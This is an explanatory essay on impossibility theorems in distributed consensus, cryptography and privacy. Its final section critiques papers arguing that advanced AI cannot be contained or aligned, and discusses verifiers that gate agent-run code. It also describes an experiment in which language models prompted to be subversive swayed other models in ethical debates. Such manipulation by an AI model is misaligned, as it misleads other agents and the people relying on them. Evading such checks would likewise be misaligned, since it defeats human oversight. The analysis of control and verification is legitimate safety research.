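The number of processes needed to tolerate *t* faults depends on both the timing and the kind of fault:

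| Kind of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous, no coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | No minimum | More than 2*t* | Impossible |
| False messages, with signatures | No minimum | More than 3*t* | Impossible |
| False messages, no signatures | More than 3*t* | More than 3*t* | Impossible |

The partially synchronous threshold for crashes is the same as in Ben-Or's protocol. A process can again wait for only *n* − *t* replies, and any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*t* members. If processes only crash, one shared member is enough to prevent contradictory decisions. If *t* processes may lie, the overlap must contain more than *t* members to guarantee that at least one is honest, so *n* must exceed 3*t*.

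Suppose there are only three processes and one may send false messages. Process 1 has input 0, process 3 has input 1, and messages between these two are slow. Process 2 is faulty and behaves towards process 1 as if its input were 0, and towards process 3 as if its input were 1. Process 1 can't distinguish this from a run in which processes 1 and 2 both have input 0 and process 3 has crashed, so it decides 0. By the same reasoning, process 3 decides 1.

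Signatures don't help, because process 2 can sign both sets of conflicting messages. Processes 1 and 3 could detect the conflict by comparing what they received, but the messages they need for this arrive only after both have decided. In a synchronous network they can compare before deciding, which is why signatures remove the threshold there.

### Safety whatever the timing

Lynch recalls that the first key idea was to prioritize agreement and validity over termination. The protocol must never violate these two safety properties, however long messages take. Only termination, the liveness property, may depend on the network eventually delivering messages on time.

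Any protocol that solves consensus under late stabilization already follows this rule. Suppose such a protocol produced a disagreement in some run with arbitrary delays. The network could stabilize just after the moment of disagreement, and the run would then satisfy the late-stabilization assumption. The protocol would have failed under that assumption, which contradicts the premise that it solves consensus there.

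The rule is useful only if waiting is harmless. An undecided database server can wait without breaking a safety property, but an AI system may have no state in which it can wait safely.

Dwork and colleagues made repeated attempts safe by having processes lock values. For crash faults, an attempt works like this:

1. A coordinator looks for a value that at least *n* − *t* processes find acceptable, meaning that they have no lock on a different value.
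2. It asks every process to lock that value, and decides once *t* + 1 processes confirm that they have.
3. A process releases its lock only if it learns of a lock on another value from the same attempt or a later one.

After a decision, *t* + 1 processes hold locks on the chosen value. That leaves at most *n* − *t* − 1 processes that can find any other value acceptable, one fewer than a coordinator needs to propose it. No later coordinator can therefore propose a different value, and the locks stay in place.

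### Paxos with three servers

Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol uses the same basic idea but allows attempts to overlap. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport 2001) explains it for processes that may crash and restart, on a network that may delay, duplicate or lose messages but doesn't corrupt them.

Suppose three servers have to agree whether Ann or Bob gets the last seat on a flight. Any server can act as leader by making a numbered proposal. So that no two proposals share a number, server 1 uses 1, 4, 7 and so on, server 2 uses 2, 5, 8, and server 3 uses 3, 6, 9.

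1. The leader picks a number and asks the servers to promise that they will accept no proposal with a lower one. Each server that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if any.
2. Once a majority has promised, the leader asks those servers to accept a value. If they reported any proposals, it must use the value from the one with the highest number. Otherwise it can choose freely.
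3. A server accepts the proposal unless it has since made a promise for a higher number.

A value is final once a majority has accepted the same proposal. Here two servers are a majority, and the leader may count itself.

Server 1 gets promises for number 1 from itself and server 2, and both accept Ann. Her seat is now final, but server 1 crashes before it can tell any other server. Server 3 would otherwise propose Bob, and it asks for promises for number 3. Server 2 promises and reports that it accepted Ann, so server 3 has to propose Ann as well. A new leader always learns of a final value this way, because any two majorities share a server.

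The promises are needed because requests can arrive late. Suppose server 1 has asked server 2 to accept Ann, but server 3's request reaches server 2 first. Server 2 promises and has nothing to report, so server 3 proposes Bob, and servers 2 and 3 accept him. When the request for Ann arrives, server 2 refuses it, so only server 1 has accepted Ann. A later leader that consults servers 1 and 2 will find Ann accepted under number 1 and Bob under number 3, and must propose Bob.

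Two rival leaders can block each other indefinitely:

1. Server 1 asks for promises for number 1, and all three servers promise.
2. Server 3 asks for promises for number 3, and all three promise.
3. Server 1 asks them to accept Ann under number 1. They all refuse, because they have promised to accept nothing below 3.
4. Server 1 tries again with number 4, and all three promise.
5. Server 3 asks them to accept Bob under number 3, and they all refuse.
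6. Server 3 tries again with number 6, and so on.

No server ever accepts a proposal, so neither passenger gets the seat, but the servers never sell it twice. The FLP theorem implies that Paxos can run forever in this way.

To make progress, the servers elect a single leader. If it can reach a majority, it succeeds as soon as it picks a number higher than any used before. Lamport points out that, by the FLP theorem, a reliable election needs either randomness or real time, for example time-outs. If a time-out is too short, a second server declares itself leader while the first is still working. That can delay the decision, as above, but can't cause disagreement.

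Paxos guarantees agreement regardless of timing, as long as servers send no false messages and keep their records. Before it replies, each server must save its promises and acceptances to storage that survives a crash. If server 2 restarted without its record of accepting Ann, servers 2 and 3 could go on to accept Bob.

A database repeats this procedure for every update, so all servers apply the same updates in the same order. A stable leader can collect promises for all future updates at once. After that, each update normally needs only the request to accept.

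### The least a protocol must know about crashes

A time-out is a guess that a silent process has crashed. In 1996 Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied how good such guesses have to be, without specifying how processes arrive at them. They gave each process a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed. It can add a process by mistake and remove it again later. The weakest class of detectors they considered has two properties:

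- Completeness: from some time on, every crashed process is permanently on the list of at least one working process.
- Accuracy: from some time on, at least one working process is on no working process's list.

Such a detector can make infinitely many mistakes about every other process, and the processes never need to know which of them is now free from suspicion. Even so, its two properties are enough for a deterministic protocol to solve consensus on an asynchronous network, provided that a majority of processes keep working. The processes take turns as coordinator, and the others wait until they hear from the coordinator or suspect it. They agree no later than when they reach a working coordinator that nobody suspects any longer.

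One can build a detector from time-outs. Every process regularly sends a message to report that it is alive, and the others suspect it if the message is late. If the message then arrives, they remove the process from their lists of suspects and allow it more time in future. Under partial synchrony, the time-outs eventually become long enough. On a fully asynchronous network, no program can provide both properties, because it could then be used to solve consensus, which the FLP theorem rules out. The timing assumption therefore remains, but only in the detector. Chandra and Toueg note that if the detector keeps failing, processes may never decide, but they never decide on different values.

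In *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg proved that processes can use any detector that makes consensus possible to construct one with the two properties above, so no weaker information is enough.

This isn't obvious, because some detectors seem impossible to compare. One detector guarantees that all working processes eventually suspect every crashed one, but guarantees only that a bare majority of processes eventually stop suspecting some particular working process. It has stronger completeness but weaker accuracy. If a majority of processes work, they can repeatedly collect fresh lists of suspects from a majority and suspect only processes that appear on every list. Eventually, every crashed process appears on all the lists, and the working process that the detector's majority trusts is missing from at least one, because any two majorities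 share a member.

Chandra and colleagues consider any failure detector that a consensus protocol can rely on. In their proof, the processes pool the detector's hints and use them to simulate that protocol. The processes look for a point, similar to the one in the FLP proof, where a single process settles the outcome. That process can't have crashed, so the others can trust it. A designer therefore needs at least a way for the processes to eventually settle on a working leader, though they may choose wrongly any number of times first.

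### The CAP theorem

Paxos servers that lose contact with the majority have to stop confirming updates. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that every networked data service faces a similar choice. In 2002 Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a version of his conjecture, now known as the CAP theorem after three properties:

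- Consistency: the service behaves as if a single machine handled all requests one at a time, so a read always returns the latest completed write.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working server eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

No service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Suppose a fault splits the servers into two groups that can't exchange messages. A customer writes a new value to a server in one group, and availability requires that server to confirm the write. Another customer then reads from a server in the other group. That server must also respond, but it hasn't received the new value, so it returns the old one, which violates consistency.

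This availability requirement is stricter than the termination condition in consensus, because a server may not wait for the network to recover. Better timing alone doesn't remove the conflict either. Gilbert and Lynch considered servers whose clocks run at the same rate, on a network that either delivers each message within a known time or loses it. They called this model partially synchronous, although it differs from both versions defined by Dwork and colleagues.

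The theorem still holds in that model, but the clocks make a weaker guarantee possible. A server can forward each request to a central server and wait for the longest possible round trip. If no reply comes, the network must have lost a message, and the server responds with the best value it has. The service is always available, and it is consistent whenever no messages are lost. Gilbert and Lynch proved that this weaker guarantee is impossible on an asynchronous network, where a server can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one.

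In *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012), Brewer wrote that the common summary of the theorem, "pick two of three", "was always misleading". A service can be both consistent and available while the network is intact, and has to give up one only during a partition. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) also objects to calling systems "consistent and available" if they may fail catastrophically in a partition, since it is odd to call such systems available.

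When a time-out expires, a server must either refuse the request and give up availability, or carry on and risk inconsistency. According to *CAP Twelve Years Later*, the choice can differ for each operation, depending on how easy a mistake would be to repair. For example, a cash machine that has lost contact with its bank might still pay out small amounts, which the bank can reconcile later, but refuse to close an account. To respond faster, some databases give up consistency even when the network is intact, though the CAP theorem doesn't require this.

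### When the faults are worse than assumed

Partial synchrony assumes that messages between working machines eventually arrive on time. On 2 November 2020 a network switch at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, partly failed, so some machines could reach each other and others couldn't. The failure affected etcd, a data store that several servers replicate using Raft, a consensus protocol similar to Paxos. One server lost contact with the leader but could still reach another. It assumed the leader had failed and kept calling elections with higher numbers, each of which forced the working leader to step down.

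The store couldn't keep a stable leader, and databases that relied on it switched to new primary machines. Engineers then had to rebuild the databases' replicas. The network fault was brief, but customers had trouble with Cloudflare's dashboard and API for more than six hours.

Cloudflare called the fault Byzantine because it looked different from different machines. Heidi Howard and Ittai Abraham replied that lost messages are a milder kind of fault, and that basic Raft doesn't guarantee progress when a link stays broken. Their description seems better, since no machine had to send a false message. It would have helped if the isolated server had checked whether others had also lost the leader before it called an election. Cloudflare reported a loss of progress in etcd but no disagreement between its servers, which is consistent with the design rule.

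In a different kind of outage, at Amazon in October 2025, a delay led to a wrong result. Amazon uses several copies of a program to update the internet addresses of DynamoDB, its database service. One copy checked that its plan for the addresses was newer than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which a clean-up process then deleted because of its age. That removed every address for the service in Amazon's northern Virginia region.

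The program's check was reliable only if the update followed quickly, so a safety property depended on timing. Paxos avoids this by having the receiving server compare proposal numbers when it accepts. If a similar check had been made where the plans were stored, the old plan would have been rejected, however late it arrived.

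## Replacing an impossible goal with a weaker one

Coin flips and timing assumptions let processes reach consensus without changing what counts as agreement. A designer who has neither can weaken the agreement condition, either by letting processes decide on slightly different numbers or by letting them decide on up to *k* different values. On a fully asynchronous network, processes can bring their numbers as close together as the designer likes, but they can't guarantee at most *k* different values if *k* or more of them may crash.

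### Agreeing approximately

*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) defined approximate agreement for processes that start with real numbers. The designer picks a distance *ε* greater than zero. All working processes must eventually stop with values within *ε* of each other and within the range of their inputs. This is enough for synchronizing clocks or combining readings from several sensors.

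If processes fail only by crashing, and a majority keep working, they can reach approximate consensus by repeated averaging. *Approximate Consensus in Presence of Crash Failures*, a University of Illinois course note, gives such an algorithm. In each round, every process sends its value to all the others and waits for *n* − *f* values, where *f* is the number of processes that may crash. It can then move to the midpoint between the smallest and largest values it received.

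Three processes measure a temperature as 18, 20 and 26 degrees, and one of them may crash, so each waits for only two values, including its own. The network delays messages so that process 1 always hears from process 2, process 2 from process 3, and process 3 from process 1:

| | Process 1 | Process 2 | Process 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 18 | 20 | 26 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 19 | 23 | 22 | 4 |
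| After round 2 | 21 | 22.5 | 20.5 | 2 |

The range at least halves in every round, whatever the delays. Any two processes receive at least one value in common, say *s*. Both midpoints therefore lie between (lowest + *s*)/2 and (*s* + highest)/2, an interval half as long as the old range. After seven rounds, the three processes' values are within 0.07 degrees of each other. With the delays in the table, the values never become exactly equal, so the algorithm doesn't contradict the FLP theorem.

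Dolev and colleagues designed their asynchronous algorithm for a harder case, in which up to *t* processes may send false values. A process waits for *n* − *t* values and discards the *t* smallest and the *t* largest. The remaining values must lie within the range of the honest values. The process then averages the smallest remaining value and every 2*t*-th value after it. If *n* is at least 5*t* + 1, the range again at least halves. With *n* = 11 and *t* = 1, it falls to a quarter or less. Later protocols need only *n* greater than 3*t*, which is the best possible on an asynchronous network, according to *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (2024).

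The processes also need a rule for when to stop. They can't measure the range of the inputs, because none of them can wait for values from all the others. Dolev and colleagues added a preliminary round in which each process discards the 2*t* smallest and 2*t* largest values it receives and starts from the average of the rest. Every honest process then starts from a value inside the range that every other honest process received, so each can calculate a safe number of rounds. These numbers may differ, so the first process to finish labels its value "halted", and the others keep using that value in later rounds. By then all honest values are close enough, and further averaging can't spread them out.

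Processes that share memory can reach approximate agreement even if all but one crash. *Non-Leaking Concurrent Objects* (2026) describes the central step of an algorithm by Schenk for inputs from a known interval, say 0 to 100. The memory holds one flag for the lower half of the interval and one for the upper half. A process raises the flag for the half that contains its value and then checks the other flag. If the other flag is up, the process changes its value to 50. Otherwise it keeps its value.

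After this step, all the values lie in the same half. Suppose a process in the lower half keeps its value. It raised the lower flag, then looked and saw that the upper flag was still down. Any process in the upper half therefore raises its flag later, finds the lower flag up, and moves to 50. No process waits for another, so a crash can't block the others.

### Allowing several decisions

Chaudhuri (1992), in *More Choices Allow More Faults*, studied a version of consensus now usually called *k*-set agreement. Each process must decide on some process's input, and together they may decide on at most *k* different values. Ordinary consensus is the case *k* = 1. Chaudhuri gave a simple protocol that tolerates *k* − 1 crashes. One way to do this is to pick *k* processes in advance and have them send their inputs to all the others. Every process decides on the first of these inputs it receives.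 At least one of the *k* senders survives, so every process that doesn't crash receives an input, and the processes decide on at most *k* different values.

Chaudhuri conjectured that more crashes make the problem unsolvable. The smallest open case had three processes, two permitted values and up to two crashes. Saks and Zaharoglou, in *Wait-Free k-Set Agreement Is Impossible*, call it a "seemingly elementary brain teaser", but it stayed open until 1993. That year, three teams independently proved the conjecture for processes that share memory: Saks and Zaharoglou, Elizabeth Borowsky and Eli Gafni, and Maurice Herlihy and Nir Shavit. Borowsky and Gafni also showed that *k* crashes are enough to make *k*-set agreement impossible with any number of processes greater than *k*.

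The proofs treat all possible runs of a protocol as one geometric shape. Herlihy and Shavit, in *The Topological Structure of Asynchronous Computability*, begin with two processes, P and Q. Each writes its input to memory and then reads what is there. A process that runs early enough reads only its own input, and otherwise it reads both. The four possible results form a line:

P read only its own – Q read both – P read both – Q read only its own

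Two results are neighbours on the line if they can occur in the same run. Suppose P has input 0 and Q has input 1. A process that read only its own input must decide on that input, because the other process may never have started, so the line begins with 0 and ends with 1. Consensus requires neighbours to match, which is impossible because the value has to change somewhere along the line. More rounds of writing and reading divide each link into three, but the line stays connected, so consensus is still impossible.

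The same line shows why approximate agreement works. If the processes decide 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 from left to right, their decisions in any run are at most 1/3 apart. A second round divides the line into nine links, which brings the decisions within 1/9 of each other.

With three processes, the line becomes a triangle. Let P, Q and R have inputs 0, 1 and 2. At each corner of the triangle, one process runs alone and decides on its own input. Along each side, two processes run without hearing from the third, so each decides on one of their two inputs. The protocol divides the triangle into small triangles. Each small triangle represents one run, and its corners are labeled with the three processes' decisions. In 2-set agreement, no small triangle may have three different decisions.

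Sperner's lemma, a result in combinatorics, states that every labelling of this kind has such a triangle. In the proof, the small triangles are rooms, and any edge with a 0 at one end and a 1 at the other is a door.

1. Doors to the outside exist only on the side of the big triangle that runs from 0 to 1. Going along that side, the label changes an odd number of times, so the number of outside doors is odd.
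2. A room with all three labels has exactly one door. Any other room has two doors or none.
3. Enter by an outside door and keep walking, never turning back through the door just used. The walk can't return to an earlier room, so it ends either outside or in a room with only one door.
4. Walks that end outside use up the outside doors in pairs. Since the number of doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a room with all three labels.

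For any protocol, that room is a run in which the processes decide on three different values.

Herlihy and Shavit proved a general theorem that determines whether processes that read and write shared memory can solve a task, however many of them crash, by comparing the shape of the possible inputs with the shape of the permitted outputs. Consensus fails because its permitted outputs form separate pieces. 2-set agreement fails because its permitted outputs, though connected, surround a hole where the runs with three different decisions would be, and the shape of a protocol's runs has no matching hole. Approximate agreement on a line is solvable because its permitted outputs have neither a gap nor a hole. Whether approximate agreement is solvable depends on the shape of the values as well as on the permitted distance. *Wait-free approximate agreement on graphs* (2021) shows that three or more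 processes can't solve the task if the values are four points on a ring and the processes must end on the same point or on neighbouring points.

Researchers could not have settled set agreement by adapting the FLP argument, which builds a bad run step by step. *Why Extension-Based Proofs Fail* (2018) proves that no argument of this kind can show that set agreement is impossible in one standard model of shared memory. A weaker goal can therefore remain impossible even when the proof that ruled out the original goal no longer applies. Lynch remarks that her guesses about whether such problems could be solved were wrong about half the time. She recommends alternating between working on an algorithm and working on an impossibility proof, because the reason one fails often suggests how to make the other succeed.

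### Satisfying seven eighths of the clauses

When a goal can be partly met, a theorem can show exactly how much of it a designer has to give up. For example, a formula may consist of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", each with three different variables. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-complete. A weaker goal is to satisfy a guaranteed share of the clauses.

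A random assignment fails a clause only if all three of its parts come out false, which has probability 1/8. On average it therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses. A fast algorithm can guarantee that share without any luck, by setting the variables one at a time and always choosing the value that leaves the higher average. Take these three clauses:

- *x* or *y* or *z*
- not *x* or *y* or not *z*
- not *x* or not *y* or *z*

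A random assignment satisfies 2.625 of them on average. If *x* is true the average falls to 2.5, and if *x* is false it rises to 2.75, so the algorithm makes *x* false. Making *y* true then satisfies all three. The average never falls, because the current average is the mean of the averages for the two choices and the algorithm picks the choice with the higher one.

In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed share of the clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. So although a fast algorithm can guarantee 87.5%, none can guarantee 87.6% unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. The theorem applies only to guarantees that cover every formula, and programs completely satisfy many formulas that arise in practice. A guarantee of 7/8 is of little use when each clause is a condition that a design has to meet.

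### Secrecy against limited attackers

A weaker goal succeeds only if it is achievable and still serves the purpose of the original. Approximate agreement does so for synchronizing clocks, but not for assigning the last seat on a flight, which must go to one passenger. In voting, dropping the transitivity of social indifference makes Arrow's other conditions achievable, but the resulting rules are oligarchies. Cryptographers have replaced several impossible goals with weaker ones and then proved how much of the original purpose these serve.

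In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a secret key at least as long as the message. Perfect secrecy means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no information about the original, however much computing power she has. After she sees the encrypted text, every message must still be possible. Each key decrypts that text to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must therefore first share a key of at least a gigabyte.

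In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali instead assumed that the eavesdropper has limited computing power. Their definition, semantic security, requires that anything she can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, she could compute almost as well without seeing that form. This rules out any public-key system that always encrypts a given message in the same way, because an eavesdropper who expects either "attack" or "retreat" could encrypt both with the public key and see which one matches.

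Goldwasser and Micali's own system therefore uses random numbers and encrypts one bit at a time. The recipient publishes a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and another number *y*. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and sends the remainder after dividing by *N*. To send a 1, the sender multiplies the square by *y* before dividing. The recipient chose *y* so that the result is then never the remainder of a square. The recipient can tell the two cases apart because she knows the primes, but nobody has published a fast way to do so without them on an ordinary computer.

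They proved that any efficient method for learning something about the message would yield an efficient method for telling these two kinds of number apart. A short key can now protect messages of any practical length, which Shannon's requirement had ruled out. In return, secrecy depends on an unproved assumption about computation. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes and break this particular system.

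### What a database may reveal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal. In her example, an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that reveals the average height of Lithuanian women then lets the attacker work out Gross's height. Dwork's proof generalizes this by giving the attacker a hint that is useless on its own but reveals a secret when combined with something learned from the database.

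The attacker learns Gross's height whether or not she is in the database, so removing her record wouldn't protect her. Dwork therefore proposed a goal that concerns only the effect of a person's own record. A randomized procedure *M* for answering questions is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers,

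Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

If *ε* is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The inequality holds regardless of what else the attacker knows or how much computing power she has.

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith showed how to achieve this by adding noise. Suppose somebody asks how many people in the database have diabetes. One person's record can change the count by at most 1. The procedure adds to the count a random number *x* with probability density (*ε*/2)e^(−*ε*|*x*|). Shifting this curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^*ε*, which is the most the definition allows. For *ε* = 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a city but can make the answer for a small village useless.

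The guarantee weakens with every question. A hundred answers with *ε* = 0.1 are together only guaranteed to meet the definition with *ε* = 10, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. A data holder must therefore limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer, and the definition doesn't specify what total *ε* is acceptable. It also doesn't protect people from what a study discovers. If a survey shows that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance may become more expensive even if she never took part. The definition guarantees that taking part makes little difference to her, which is the assurance a survey needs to offer. The United States Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census.

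### Hiding how a program works

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that people can run it but can't work out how it does its job. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues considered the ideal version, in which the rewritten text reveals nothing that an attacker couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of her choice. They proved that no obfuscator achieves this for every program. Their counterexample uses two long random passwords, *a* and *b*, and combines two functions in one program:

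- C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes the text of a program, runs it on *a* for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is *b*.

An attacker who has any program text that computes C can give it to D and get 1. An attacker who can only run the two functions will almost certainly never guess *a*, so she can't distinguish C from a function that always returns 0. Every obfuscated version therefore reveals something that running the program doesn't. A single family of programs defeats every obfuscator, whereas in the halting problem each candidate decider is defeated by a program built from that candidate.

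Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that no efficient attacker can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and compute the same function. This definition doesn't mention secrets, and at first its use was unclear. In 2007 Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides as much as any obfuscator can. If some version B of a program P hides a secret, then padding P to the length of B and obfuscating it hides the secret too. This is because the obfuscated B reveals nothing that B doesn't, since anyone who has B can run the obfuscator on it, and an efficient attacker can't tell the obfuscated P from the obfuscated B.

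The argument doesn't show that a version like B exists for a given program, and for Barak's counterexample none does. Researchers had to prove separately what the weaker kind of obfuscation could do in particular cases. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate obfuscator for all programs expressed as logical circuits. They used it to build functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. That year, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters also used indistinguishability obfuscation to turn an ordinary secret-key system into a public-key one.

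The 2013 candidate's security depended on a new, little-tested mathematical tool, and other cryptographers soon broke several constructions that used similar tools. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai built an obfuscator whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Their construction is far too slow for ordinary software, and a large quantum computer would break one of the four assumptions.

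## Undecidability arguments against AI alignment

When cryptographers weakened an impossible goal, they could tell from the proof exactly which requirement to give up. Rice's theorem is equally exact. It rules out a checker that can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given nontrivial property of program behavior. Several papers on AI safety start from this theorem and conclude that nobody can contain or align a sufficiently advanced AI system. Developers need to know about the programs they actually build, not every possible program, so each paper needs a further premise to apply the theorem to those programs.

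### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting problem to machines far more intelligent than people. Their argument, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program *R*, which takes the state of the world *D* as input and acts on the world.
2. Containing the machine means stopping *R* whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that returns a correct yes or no.
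3. No algorithm computes Harm for every program and input. The proof follows that of Rice's theorem, with a harmful action as the wrapper's second step. A program called HaltHarm simulates any given Turing machine *T* on an input *I* and then does something harmful, so Harm would solve the halting problem.
4. A superintelligent machine can simulate any program, its input may contain any program, and at least one harmful action is open to it.
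5. So no algorithm can contain it.

The proof in step 3 is correct, but steps 3 and 4 don't imply step 5. Suppose *R* simulates whatever program it receives, discards the result and always returns 0. It meets the conditions in step 4 but never harms anybody. A useful machine would act on the results of its simulations, so the argument needs a stronger premise about how those results affect the world.

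Step 2 also requires more than safety does. A control program that blocks everything it can't prove harmless never lets harm through, though it also blocks some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks remain possible, at best with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, but they don't mention that all the errors could be false alarms. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes further than the paper's theorem.

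A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which pointed out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers can also write programs to be easier to verify.

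HaltHarm is a single program, and no algorithm can determine for every input whether it does harm, so choosing one program is not enough. CSER's reply therefore depends mostly on its other point, that developers could build an AI system that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued against restricted programs, saying that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require machines written in unrestricted languages, with the state of the world as input. CSER replied that such problems aren't arbitrary, and that a capable system would run routines that are likely to finish and to help. It also granted that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

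### Agents that write code or change themselves

The best answer to CSER is that a general-purpose agent may need to do what CSER would have developers avoid. AI agents already write and run programs as an ordinary part of their work. An agent that also follows instructions from users and web pages might end up running almost any program. CSER expects the agent to pick sensible routines, which is reasonable for typical use but doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker who supplies the code.

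A developer can still control what the code can do. As with eBPF programs in Linux, an agent could write whatever it wanted but run only programs that passed a verifier. The verifier would accept only safe programs, though it would also reject some safe ones. The developer faces the general problem only if the agent must be allowed to run every safe program.

Self-modification raises the same issue, since a proof about a program may not apply after the program changes itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. According to its theorem, if a rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and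 its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

The theorem doesn't establish his conclusion that no algorithm can tell, from a system's current certified safety, whether that safety will survive the next modification. If running forever counts as unsafe, a rule that replaces every program with one that runs forever meets all his conditions. Yet anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that its successor won't be. Under this rule, whether safety survives is undecidable only for programs whose current safety is unknown.

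A different example does support his conclusion. Suppose each current system only stores and displays the text of some program, and its successor runs that program. All the current systems are safe, but their successors can be any program, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which successors are safe.

This result still concerns only procedures that accept all safe modifications and no others. A developer could instead require a proof that each new version is safe and reject the rest. Or the developer could let everything change except a final step that replaces any forbidden output with a permitted one, so that the system could keep changing what it computes without ever producing a forbidden output. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably counts such measures as sacrificing generality, but his paper doesn't show that they would make a system useless.

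He also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor would itself be general and would need its own supervisor. That is true of a supervisor that must settle every case unaided, but not of one that, like the Linux kernel in BCF, only checks proofs that another program has found.

### From undecidable to misaligned

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion, that misalignment is inevitable and attempts to enforce uniform alignment are futile. They infer this from a proof in the supplement to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. The proof uses the halting problem to show that it is undecidable whether AI agents are controllable and whether their behaviour will converge.

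Undecidability means that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it is aligned, not that there are no aligned systems. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever divides by zero, but the static analyzer Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software never does.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the paper, argues informally for the missing step. It claims that a sufficiently general system will meet true statements that it can't prove in its formal framework, and must then decide by heuristics or external data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes. But an unpredictable decision isn't necessarily harmful, and a system can decline to act on a statement it can't prove.

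The preprint treats misalignment as unavoidable and recommends using many AI agents with different goals, so that no single agent dominates. It argues that the probability of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. This holds only if the agents fail independently, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data. Even then, the low probability helps only if the harmless agents can stop the harmful ones. With three independent agents that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all three do is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

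To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates between language models under two configurations. One used proprietary models and a human expert in AI ethics who tried to change their positions. The other used open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were prompted to be subversive. One question was how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The participants took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row.

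The researchers analysed 1,029 comments. They combined measures of meaning, emotional tone and complexity into an index of each participant's opinion stability, and counted a sharp drop in the index as a change of opinion. The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions and kept to a few clusters of ideas. The open models changed often, mostly under the influence of the subversive agents, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters.

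Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience. The experiment gives little support for that, because the agents only exchanged comments, and nobody measured whether one agent prevented another from doing harm. The variety could equally mean that the open models are easy to manipulate, and the paper reports that the subversive agents amplified riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia. The two configurations also differed in the models and in who provoked them, so the results can't show that openness caused the difference. The "proprietary" group also included LLaMA, whose weights Meta publishes.

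### Undecidable and merely expensive

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed neural network of finite size that reads inputs of limited length. Such a network always produces its output after a known number of operations, so one could in principle try every input, but in practice this would take too much computation. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with one byte per pixel, takes up 6,272 bits, so there are 2^6,272 possible images of that size.

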